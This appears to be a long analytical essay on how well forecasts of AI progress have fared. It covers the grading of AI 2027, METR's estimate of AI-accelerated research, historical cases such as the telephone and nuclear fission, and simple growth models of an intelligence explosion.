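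Older and broader records look less one-sided. Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey of AI researchers, which Yudkowsky used to show that answers depended on wording, also asked about 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that, overall, the researchers had got the pace of progress about right. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Getting about half right could be excellent or poor, depending on how bold the predictions were, and without a probability for each one, we can't tell whether the forecasters were overconfident.

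### The mathematics milestones

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Before 2026, six of them were unsolved. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. In November, AI helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers.

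Few forecasters had expected anything like this so soon. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem of this kind. AI did so less than two years after the survey. In the LEAP panel's first months in 2025, its experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027. Todd's own figure was 7% by December 2027.

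These forecasts cover any Millennium problem, so the chance of solving a particular one can be no higher. If we spread 10% evenly over the six unsolved problems, each gets less than 2%. The deadline was 2027, so the implied chance for 2026 alone would be lower still. Someone who had forecast both proofs separately, a year ahead, would probably have given each a 1% or 2% chance.

A 10% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens. This surprise and the Olympiad and FrontierMath results all depended on how quickly AI got better at mathematics, so they are closer to one large surprise than to several small ones, and are weaker evidence against the forecasters than separate surprises would be. LEAP's experts also disagreed more than their average shows. The most optimistic quarter gave at least even odds by 2030, while the most pessimistic quarter gave 10% or less.

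Todd thinks his mistake was to expect a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. A wide gap would have made FrontierMath scores a poor guide to the Millennium problems, but the proofs followed within months of a jump in those scores. A forecaster could have used the scores to see the proofs coming in early 2026, but only by already knowing that the gap was small.

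### How AI 2027 has been graded

*AI 2027* is a useful test because it makes numerical predictions for the first two years of its scenario, and its authors have graded them. They estimate a pace for each prediction, where 100% means events are on schedule and 50% means they are moving half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company's valuation rising from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion only in October, and the authors graded the pace at 44%.

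The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of what AI 2027 had predicted, though individual results varied a lot.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
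| AI's speed-up of software research, February 2026 | On schedule (100%) | 17% of the predicted pace |

The September revenue figures come from Todd. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained in comments on the blog Second Thoughts that the low 17% figure mostly reflects a change in their view of the starting point. They now think AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they believed when they wrote the scenario. The speed-up has grown at about the rate they expected, but from a lower base. Their estimates of the speed-up are educated guesses, since nobody can observe it directly.

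The result for time horizons depends on which of the group's forecasts you check. Progress was at 104% of the pace expected from a central run of the model behind the scenario. It was at only 66% of the pace shown in the published graph, which contained an error but was the only version readers had in 2025.

The overall grade also depends on how the authors combine the measures. It rises to 75% if they average the individual predictions instead of the categories, or to 84% if they take the median. They prefer to average the categories because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which they consider less important. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By then they had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so not all of the increase came from faster progress.

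The scenario has predicted the course of events less accurately than the trends. In it, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February the forecasters who wrote it judged the real lead to be two months at most. China also merges its AI projects into one national effort in the scenario, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says does not appear to have happened. The forecasters' worst error was about how prominent an issue AI would become with the public, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen.

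Lifland explained on AXRP that the writers of AI 2027 wanted a story that was as plausible as possible for its level of detail, set in what they saw as one of the most likely years for a takeoff. The most likely year can easily come before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, and Kokotajlo's median had already moved later before publication. They therefore expected reality to run somewhat behind the story, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean they were too optimistic by that amount.

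The speed-up of research had been the scenario's weakest measure, but in November 2026 it became the most alarming. METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. According to an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario.

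The figure is uncertain because it depends on assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. Under other assumptions, METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9. It concluded that training compute wasn't the cause, but the public version of the report leaves out the evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that Anthropic's extra computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration, which would mean that less of it is due to AI.

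### How the arrival dates have moved

The AI 2027 team has published a series of forecasts for when coding will be fully automated. Its December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the median date about three to five years later than its April model had. The paper attributes the shift to improvements in the model, including a correction for diminishing returns to research, and little in the world had changed to justify it.

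Kokotajlo's personal forecast moved from about 2027 to 2029, a smaller shift than the model's. Other forecasters had lengthened their timelines that year for different reasons. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that its author had thought quite possible.

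The forecast dates then moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median moved to mid-2028 in the spring of 2026 and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's August median was January 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070. The group's three methods of estimating the date, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, gave similar answers. The group took this as a somewhat encouraging sign and said they felt more confident.

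The METR report came out less than three months later. Even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had been less than 4%. Everyone who wrote the update now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. This milestone is harder than full coding automation, so Lifland's forecast moved by more than two years in a single season.

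These revisions were large compared with the time left. Kokotajlo's date moved about two years later and then two years earlier while the target was only a few years away, and the first move came mostly from rebuilding the model. It is reasonable to change a forecast when surprising evidence arrives, and one 4% surprise in a long series of forecasts would be normal. The agreement between the three methods in August turned out to be weak evidence that they were right, perhaps because the same people had chosen the inputs for all of them.

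Tadepalli argues that the November revision goes too far in another way. Faster AI research at Anthropic is much stronger evidence that AI will automate AI research than that such an AI will soon outperform top experts at everything else, which may require data from fields where AI companies can't easily collect it. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI with this broader ability will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli thinks the METR report shouldn't change the mind of anyone who already expected a bottleneck between automating AI research and reaching that broader ability.

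### Inputs, milestones and dates for general AI

Forecasters have usually predicted the inputs to AI more accurately than its outputs. Computing power grew mostly as *AI 2027* predicted, though the largest single training run may be an exception. Sarma and colleagues argue that inputs are informative about the future because computing power depends on hardware costs, which change fairly steadily, and investment reflects the judgement of people risking their own money. The computing power available next year also depends on chip orders and data centres that companies have already started paying for.

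Inputs can be hard to forecast too. Open Philanthropy analyzed a forecasting tournament on the website Metaculus and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. They seem to have misjudged how much ability a given amount of computing power would produce, since general pessimism about AI would have made all their forecasts too low.

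*AI 2027* attributes most of its uncertainty to this relationship, which limits what a good forecast of inputs can achieve. Suppose everyone knows that computing power will quadruple every year. If one forecaster thinks a milestone needs 64 times as much as today and another thinks it needs 4,096 times as much, their dates are three and six years away, and measuring computing power more carefully won't settle the disagreement.

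Revenue is harder to classify because it pays for future inputs but also depends on how useful AI has become. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. LEAP's superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. Todd may have overcorrected, since his prediction of $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of the year now looks high, though the likely figure is still within his range.

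Forecasts of general AI are a different case because none of them has come due. Researchers in a large 2022 survey gave a median date of 2060 for machines that outperform people at every task. A year later the median was 2047. In the same surveys, the median date for machines that could take over every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasters on Metaculus went from expecting AGI in about 50 years to expecting it in about five. Sarma and colleagues see a meaningful signal in the fact that these forecasts all moved earlier, but point out that nobody can check calibration without resolved forecasts.

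Forecast dates for AI milestones have shifted, in one case moving 13 years closer in a single year. LEAP's experts still expect AGI much later than the AI Futures Project does. In spring 2026 they gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median year of 2050 if that happens. Their definition requires AI to beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human worker. That definition is demanding, but hardly enough to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

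### Early scoring, unclear endings and wording

AI forecasters' records suggest that they expect milestones too late, partly because of when people score the forecasts. A forecast of 2030 can be proved too late as soon as the milestone happens, but it can't be proved too early until 2030. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten milestones a median date of 2030, and two have happened by 2026. Anyone who scores only those two will conclude that the forecaster always underestimates AI, even though the other eight have no result yet.

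The Olympiad question asked participants to predict the year of AI's first gold medal, so it could be scored in 2025 only because AI had won one. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) offers a smaller example. One of its ten predictions for the year was that AI wouldn't be able to play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without special help. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, and another Anthropic model finished a second Pokémon game in about 50 hours in June, so the prediction had apparently failed by the summer. If no model had managed this, nobody could have counted the prediction as a success before December.

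*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It lists three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that openly available models would fade.

Early scoring doesn't explain all of these results. The LEAP forecasts of FrontierMath scores were for a fixed date, and the score had reached 94% by September, so the forecast of 32% for December was too low whatever happens next. The Steinhardt forecasts and the revenue forecasts for 2025 also had fixed dates, and people waited until those dates to score them.

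Some forecasting questions have resolution criteria that may not match what readers had in mind. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance before 2030. But to count, the AI must have operated independently and the proof must appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Journals can take years to review and publish an important proof, so a forecaster who foresaw the September 2026 result exactly might reasonably have given a date of 2028 or later, and would look wrong to someone who compared that date with the news.

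Time-horizon forecasts have a similar problem, because the same forecast could be far too low, about right or far too high for the same AI systems in the same month, depending on the tasks. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research reports that on programming tasks where success is easy to check, AI's time horizon at a 50% success rate seems to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be about four times as long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found an error in the opposite direction by comparing *AI 2027* with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizon was more than 110 times as long as either company's.

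Survey forecasts are also hard to interpret because of how they are collected and analysed. Sarma and colleagues report that different wordings of the same definition can move the median date by 10 to 15 years, as much as the whole change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Those two surveys also drew on different groups, since the organisers went from two conferences to six publication venues. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each researcher gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts must fit a complete curve to each researcher's three points and combine the curves, and there are several defensible ways to do both.

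Survey results can also be misreported. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the LEAP panel, described the panel's average expert as giving a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. A commenter argued that this misstated what the answers to that question meant.

### A record that could settle the question

To test whether forecast error shrinks as a milestone approaches, organisers would choose a set of questions before anyone knew which would turn out to be interesting, and keep the tasks and wording fixed. Forecasters would answer each question several times, for example three years, one year and three months before its deadline. The organisers would compare each answer with a simple extrapolation of the trend as of that day. They would wait for every deadline to pass, including those for milestones that were never reached.

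In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question about AI's impact from its first survey, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. More questions from the 2022 tournament will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

Comparing the approach with the aftermath would require the same procedure, with equal lead times, on both sides of the threshold. That isn't possible yet, but a rough substitute is to compare year-ahead forecast errors before and after the acceleration that METR dates to October 2025. Forecasts for 2025 were only a few points off on SWE-bench, while forecasts for 2026 were about 60 points off on FrontierMath. The acceleration probably doesn't explain most of that larger error, because AI had already beaten the end-of-2026 forecasts for both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench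 Pro by December 2025, only about two months after the acceleration began. The two benchmarks also differ, and AI was at different stages of progress on them. A fair test needs benchmarks that are still far from their ceilings both before and after the acceleration, but AI systems now reach those ceilings so quickly that few benchmarks last long enough.

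## How forecasts of a technology's consequences have fared

Even someone who knew exactly when AI would reach each milestone could be badly wrong about what happened next. Most of the evidence on this comes from other technologies, because it is too early to check most predictions about AI's effects.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development. By the time those effects are visible, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He called this the dilemma of control. For example, Americans had bought millions of cars before governments did much about exhaust fumes.

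If he was right, the aftermath of transformative AI is hardest to forecast during the approach, when it is also easiest to influence. He advised people to make decisions they could later correct or reverse, rather than try to predict better.

Collingridge's claim is hard to test as it stands. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point out that he was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. If someone makes a good forecast, Collingridge's supporters can always answer that the technology was no longer in its early stage.

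*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that experience since the 1970s refutes the dilemma's most extreme form. Some effects of a new technology are easier to foresee because they depend on familiar physical processes. Even if a factory uses an untried process, known chemistry determines what its waste does to a river. Effects are harder to foresee when they involve a newly discovered mechanism, when they depend on how people respond, or when the technology is a broad and poorly defined set of abilities. AI has effects of both kinds. Engineers can estimate a data centre's electricity needs from the chips it will hold, but they have no comparable way to work out what employers, voters and armies will do with a system that can do many kinds of work.

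*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is the most direct comparison between forecasts of inventions and forecasts of their effects. Wise checked predictions that Americans made in those years against what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Experts in the relevant field did no better than anyone else.

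This counts against the idea that consequences are generally easier to foresee than inventions, but the comparison isn't quite fair to people who forecast effects. Suppose an invention has a 60% chance of arriving, and a 70% chance of causing a certain effect if it does. A forecast of the invention then has a 60% chance of being right, but a forecast of the effect has only a 42% chance, assuming nothing else could cause it. Yet the person forecasting the effect may understand society better than the other forecaster understands engineering. A fair test would judge forecasts of effects only for inventions that arrived. Effects also come later than the inventions that cause them, so forecasts of effects tend to have longer lead times.

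### The telephone and the internet

The best-known study of how people foresaw one technology's effects is *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool. Pool collected 186 predictions from a period of 65 years, beginning with the telephone's invention in 1876. According to *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002), he separated predictions that were only about how people would use the telephone from predictions about how society would change, either because of a particular use or because telephones had become common. He then asked which forecasts had been good, which had gone wrong, and why.

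He found that the best forecasters had considered the technology and the market together. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell compared the network he envisaged to the supply of gas and water. Wires from homes and businesses would meet at a central office, which could connect any two of them. Telephone companies built roughly that. But the people who expected the telephone to defeat crime were mostly journalists and reformers, and neither telephone engineers nor the police shared their view. According to Elon University, people also predicted that the telephone would strengthen democracy, help grassroots organisers and let people move out of the cities.

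Many people thought the telephone would be used for broadcasting. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* describes a telephone newspaper that opened in Hungary in 1893 and gained more than six thousand subscribers, who could listen to news, stock prices, plays and concerts. These people were right that the public would want to listen to such programs at home, but they chose the wrong technology, since radio later took over the business.

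Forecasts of a technology's consequences are difficult to score because, as Pool warned, explaining the past is almost as hard as predicting the future. He argued that the telephone helped people move to the suburbs but also helped companies crowd into skyscrapers, since offices on the fortieth floor would be impractical if every message needed a messenger boy. Someone who forecast that the telephone would empty the cities and someone who forecast the opposite would therefore both be partly right.

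Book and Frontani applied Pool's method to 244 predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995. They didn't grade the predictions, because most were too vague, such as the one by Nicholas Negroponte of MIT that the internet would create "a new, global social fabric". Most of the numerical forecasts were about how many people would use the internet. Negroponte guessed a billion by 2000, more than twice the actual figure. Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, said in 1994 that there would be 300 million users by the end of the decade, which was close.

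The forecasts that people can score are largely about adoption, which falls between a technology's arrival and its effects on society. Several forecasters also correctly foresaw particular uses, including online banking and buying airline tickets. The record is weakest, or at least hardest to assess, on how society changed as a result. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on a reading of many old predictions, gives a similar impression: futurists were fairly good at judging what would become feasible but showed little ability to foresee long-term social consequences.

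### Nuclear fission

The history of nuclear weapons better supports the view that a technology's consequences can be easier to foresee than its arrival. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association that hopes of releasing the atom's energy were "moonshine", as the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported. Leo Szilard, then in London, read about the speech and, by his own account, soon thought of the chain reaction, in which a neutron sets off a nuclear reaction that releases more neutrons, which set off further reactions. He patented the idea in 1934, according to the Nuclear Museum.

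Szilard was right that a chain reaction was possible, but he didn't know how to make one. He first tried beryllium, which didn't work. A physicist who knew him told Web of Stories that beryllium had looked like an easy source of neutrons because measurements of atomic weights were still inaccurate. Szilard needed the fission of uranium, which two German chemists discovered by accident at the end of 1938.

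*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recounts how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about chain reactions. Fermi answered "Nuts!", then explained that he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Fermi produced a chain reaction in 1942, so his forecast had a Brier score of 0.81. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. He could see what the consequence would be without a better estimate of the probability.

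Some people foresaw the consequence much earlier. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells described atomic energy in industry and a war fought with atomic bombs. Szilard read it before he had his idea, and later recalled that he hadn't thought the story might come true. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in Britain, wrote a memorandum on how to build a bomb. They thought it would need about a pound of uranium-235, roughly a hundredth of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb. Despite this underestimate, they correctly reasoned that no shelter would protect a city and that the best defence would be to threaten the enemy with a similar weapon, as both sides later did in the Cold War.

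A group of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck and including Szilard, wrote the Franck Report in June 1945, about five weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly by secrecy, because the basic science was already widely known, and that using the bomb without warning would start an arms race immediately. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years and two months after the report. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had expected the Soviets to need up to twenty years. As late as July 1949, the CIA thought 1953 was the most likely date.

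In 1941 a British government committee concluded that the material for the first atomic bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, which was about a year and a half too early. The Franck group's forecast of when a rival would copy the bomb looked further ahead and missed by a few months. But this consequence was much easier to predict than the first bomb's arrival, because by 1945 the Americans had shown that building a bomb was possible and roughly how long it took. The group also had plenty of historical evidence about how rival states respond to a new weapon.

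Later consequences were harder to foresee. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said that if the arms race continued, some nuclear weapons would certainly go off within ten years. No country has used one in war since 1945. Forecasts about nuclear power were wrong in both directions. In 1954 the head of the American atomic energy agency expected electricity "too cheap to meter". By the 1970s, many experts thought reactors posed a catastrophic and unmanageable risk, and Collingridge considered nuclear power the strongest example of his dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* calls nuclear power's safety record a remarkable success. It puts the expected deaths from the Chernobyl disaster at about 4,000, and deaths from coal-fired power station pollution in the United States at 13,200 in 2010 alone.

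Experts predicted the nuclear arms race better than they had predicted the bomb, but they predicted almost nothing else about the aftermath as accurately. Fission is also only one case, and people remember it partly because Szilard was right, while they forget physicists who took out patents in 1934 on things that turned out to be impossible.

### AI's predicted effects so far

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025 American regulators had approved hundreds of AI tools for radiology. That year, American hospitals offered a record number of training places in the field, about 1,200, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about reading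 images and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

His forecast combined a claim about the technology with a claim about its effect. The claim about the technology did much better, since AI matched or beat specialists on many narrow image-reading tasks. The predicted effect didn't follow because radiologists also talk to doctors and patients, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Faster reading also makes scans cheaper, so hospitals order more of them. An economist who knew nothing about neural networks could have foreseen most of this in 2016, much as Pool would have expected.

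People also overestimated AI's effect on elections. In January 2024, with about half the world's adults due to vote that year, some 1,500 experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most serious global risk of the next two years. Many commentators expected a flood of convincing fake videos. After the year's main elections, Meta reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that fact-checkers had identified on its platforms. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and the figure doesn't measure how many votes the content changed. The warnings may also have partly prevented the harm they predicted, since they led technology companies and election officials to prepare for fakes. Still, ordinary lies and crudely edited videos seem to have been easy enough to make that political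 campaigns had little need for AI.

The most prominent forecast about jobs can't be proved wrong until 2030. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Payroll data from 2025 showed employment falling among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, though economists disagreed about how much of the decline AI had caused.

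A laboratory trial gives a cleaner result than any of these because forecasters committed to their predictions before they knew the outcome. The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned novices to do molecular biology tasks with or without help from language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the predictions of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Most of these forecasters expected the models to be more useful than they were.

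These errors are the opposite of those in forecasts of AI milestones, where people usually expected too little. They may arise because people picture a new ability and then imagine everyone using it at once and to full effect. But forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI companies' revenue, and METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic surprised even the AI Futures Project. Forecasts were too bold about hospitals, voters and laboratory experiments, where AI's effect depends on other people and on physical work, and too cautious about software and the AI companies themselves. Four or five cases are too few to establish this pattern, but it fits both Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption is slow and their critics' reply that AI companies don't have to wait for wider adoption.

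### What forecasters expect from faster AI research

Few people have asked forecasters for probabilities about what comes after transformative AI. In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 people with experience of forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters for such probabilities (METR, 2025).

The forecasters first estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has quadrupled. The forecasters then estimated the chance of four extreme events, such as world energy consumption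 doubling or halving in a single year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19.

| Median forecast | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of the four extreme events | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The groups' estimates of whether progress would accelerate differed by a factor of 2.5, and they nearly agreed once they assumed that AI could do month-long research projects better than people. Their estimates for the extreme events differed by a factor of at least 36. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close that gap, because both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions. The superforecasters had started so low that their estimates hardly changed in absolute terms.

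In their written reasons, the experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether such an acceleration meant AGI. They also doubted that AGI would have such effects, citing physical and technical limits and human intervention. So the two groups disagreed much less about whether AI research would speed up than about how that would affect the world.

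One of the groups may be well calibrated, but they can't both be, so at least some well-informed people are far too confident in their forecasts of the aftermath. The study is also small, and its medians are fragile because individual answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. METR chose experts with experience of forecasting AI trends, who don't represent AI researchers in general.

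Waiting may not show which group is right either. Even if the experts are right to give an extreme event an 18% chance, it will probably not happen, so its absence would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters. If it did happen, that would be very strong evidence against them.

### Differences from an aftermath shaped by AI

In every past case, including the telephone and the nuclear reactor, humans did the inventing and adapting that followed, at a human pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate the pace, the paper compresses the last hundred years into ten. The United States would then start its atomic bomb project in October 1926 and drop a bomb on Hiroshima three months later,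 and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. At that speed, the four years between the Franck Report and the first Soviet bomb would shrink to five months.

The paper acknowledges that if everything accelerated equally, the same events would happen sooner. A forecaster could then use the historical record after adjusting the dates. But people would still think, learn and negotiate at their usual speed. Mathematics and computer science would accelerate more than drug development, which has to wait for slow experiments, so the order of events could change. In 1945, diplomats had time to discuss international control of nuclear weapons before a second country had one. They failed to agree, but if technology had advanced much faster, they might not have had time to meet.

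The old cases should be most useful where people remain the slowest part of the process. If patients, courts and regulators still decide how a hospital uses AI, the history of radiology is a fair guide even with much better AI. The arms race after 1945 may also be a fair guide to how governments will respond to one another, as long as people still run them. The cases are least useful for predicting effects that depend on the goals of AI systems, or on inventions that AI makes and puts to use without waiting for people. Forecasters in 1945 had centuries of evidence about how rival states behave, but nobody has comparable evidence about highly capable AI systems acting on their own. Better AI might also help people forecast, an advantage that early forecasters of the telephone's effects lacked.

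The most useful new evidence would come from conditional forecasts, in which forecasters say now what they expect to happen within, say, two years of AI reaching a particular ability. Organisers would score only the forecasts whose condition came true. This would separate errors about an ability's consequences from errors about its arrival, which Wise's comparison could not do. Active Site's trial shows that the method can work on a small scale.

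Organisers could start by asking forecasters about software companies and AI laboratories, where AI already does much of the work. They could ask for predictions of staff numbers, the number of security failures and how often people still review what the AI produces, then ask for the same predictions about hospitals or law firms that have barely changed. If forecasts were much less accurate where AI does most of the work, even with equal lead times and after allowing for the faster pace, that would support Vinge's view that machine intelligence makes the future harder to foresee. If they were about as accurate, the telephone and the atomic bomb would be better guides to what follows transformative AI than they now appear.

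## What growth models can and cannot say about a takeoff

According to the feedback argument, AI trends will become hard to extrapolate once AI does much of the research that improves it. Economists and other researchers have turned this argument into equations that show how much a forecast depends on the strength of the feedback. Researchers can then try to estimate that strength from data.

### A small change in one exponent

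Let $A$ be a measure of how good AI is, such as how efficiently its software uses computing power. Many of the models are versions of one equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

The left side is how fast $A$ rises, $k$ sets the initial pace, and $r$ is the strength of the feedback. When $r$ is 1, AI that is twice as good improves twice as fast, so $A$ grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. When $r$ is below 1, $A$ keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. When $r$ is above 1, the percentage keeps rising and $A$ becomes infinite at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

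In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The singularity is better understood as a date before which some factor missing from the equation must become dominant.

Suppose $A$ starts at 1 and its initial growth rate is ln 3 a year, or about 1.1, which would triple it annually if the rate stayed constant. For $r$ above 1, the solution is

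$$A(t) = \left[1 - (r-1)kt\right]^{-1/(r-1)}$$

This becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, after $1/(\ln 3 \times (r-1))$ years. That is about 18 years for $r = 1.05$, 4.6 years for $r = 1.2$ and 1.0 years for $r = 1.9$.

| Years from start | $A$ if $r = 0.8$ | $A$ if $r = 1$ | $A$ if $r = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 18 |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 217 |
| 4 | 23 | 81 | About 38,000 |

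After one year, the paths for $r = 1$ and $r = 1.2$ differ by about 15%, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve, ranging from 1.5 to 10 times a year, partly because they cover different parts of the process. By the fourth year the two paths differ by a factor of more than 400, but by then the takeoff is nearly over.

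Some of this divergence is the usual effect of a longer lead time. To separate the two, let $g$ be the growth rate at the time of the forecast. Over the next $\tau$ years, $A$ grows by a factor of

$$\left[1 - (r-1)g\tau\right]^{-1/(r-1)}$$

Suppose a forecaster knows $g$ exactly but knows only that $r$ is between 1 and 1.2. At the start, the forecast for one year ahead is growth by a factor of 3.0 to 3.5. Three years later, if $r$ is really 1.2, the growth rate has nearly tripled, and the forecast for one year ahead has widened to growth by a factor of 25 to 177.

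However, $g$ and $\tau$ appear in the formula only as a product, so after three years, a forecast for the next four months is exactly as precise as the original forecast for a year. In this model, a takeoff reduces how far ahead people can forecast, but a given amount of progress is as predictable as before. To get Vinge's wall, we would have to add something else, such as an unpredictable change in $r$.

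### Growth without a singularity

The equation has no room for growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord shows that this is a real possibility by replacing $kA^r$ with a general function $f(A)$. The time $A$ takes to rise from its starting value $A_0$ to infinity is

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{f(A)}\,dA$$

If this integral is finite and $f(A)$ stays positive, there is a singularity. If $f(A) = A\ln A$, the integral is infinite, so $A$ is finite at every date. Starting from $A = 3$, where the growth rate is again ln 3 a year, $A$ reaches about 20 after one year, 3,400 after two and 3.8 billion after three.

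Such growth looks like a rare special case when improvement is continuous, but Ord argues that it becomes the normal case once we allow for generation time, the time one AI system needs to help produce its improved successor. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can fit into a year, so their finite improvements can't add up to infinity.

A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Ord borrows the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's example of AI researchers that run on the computers they are improving. As in Christiano's example, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes two years, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the second generation took half as long as the first, the third took a third as long as the first, and the hundredth took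 a hundredth as long, the total time would have no limit and there would be no singularity.

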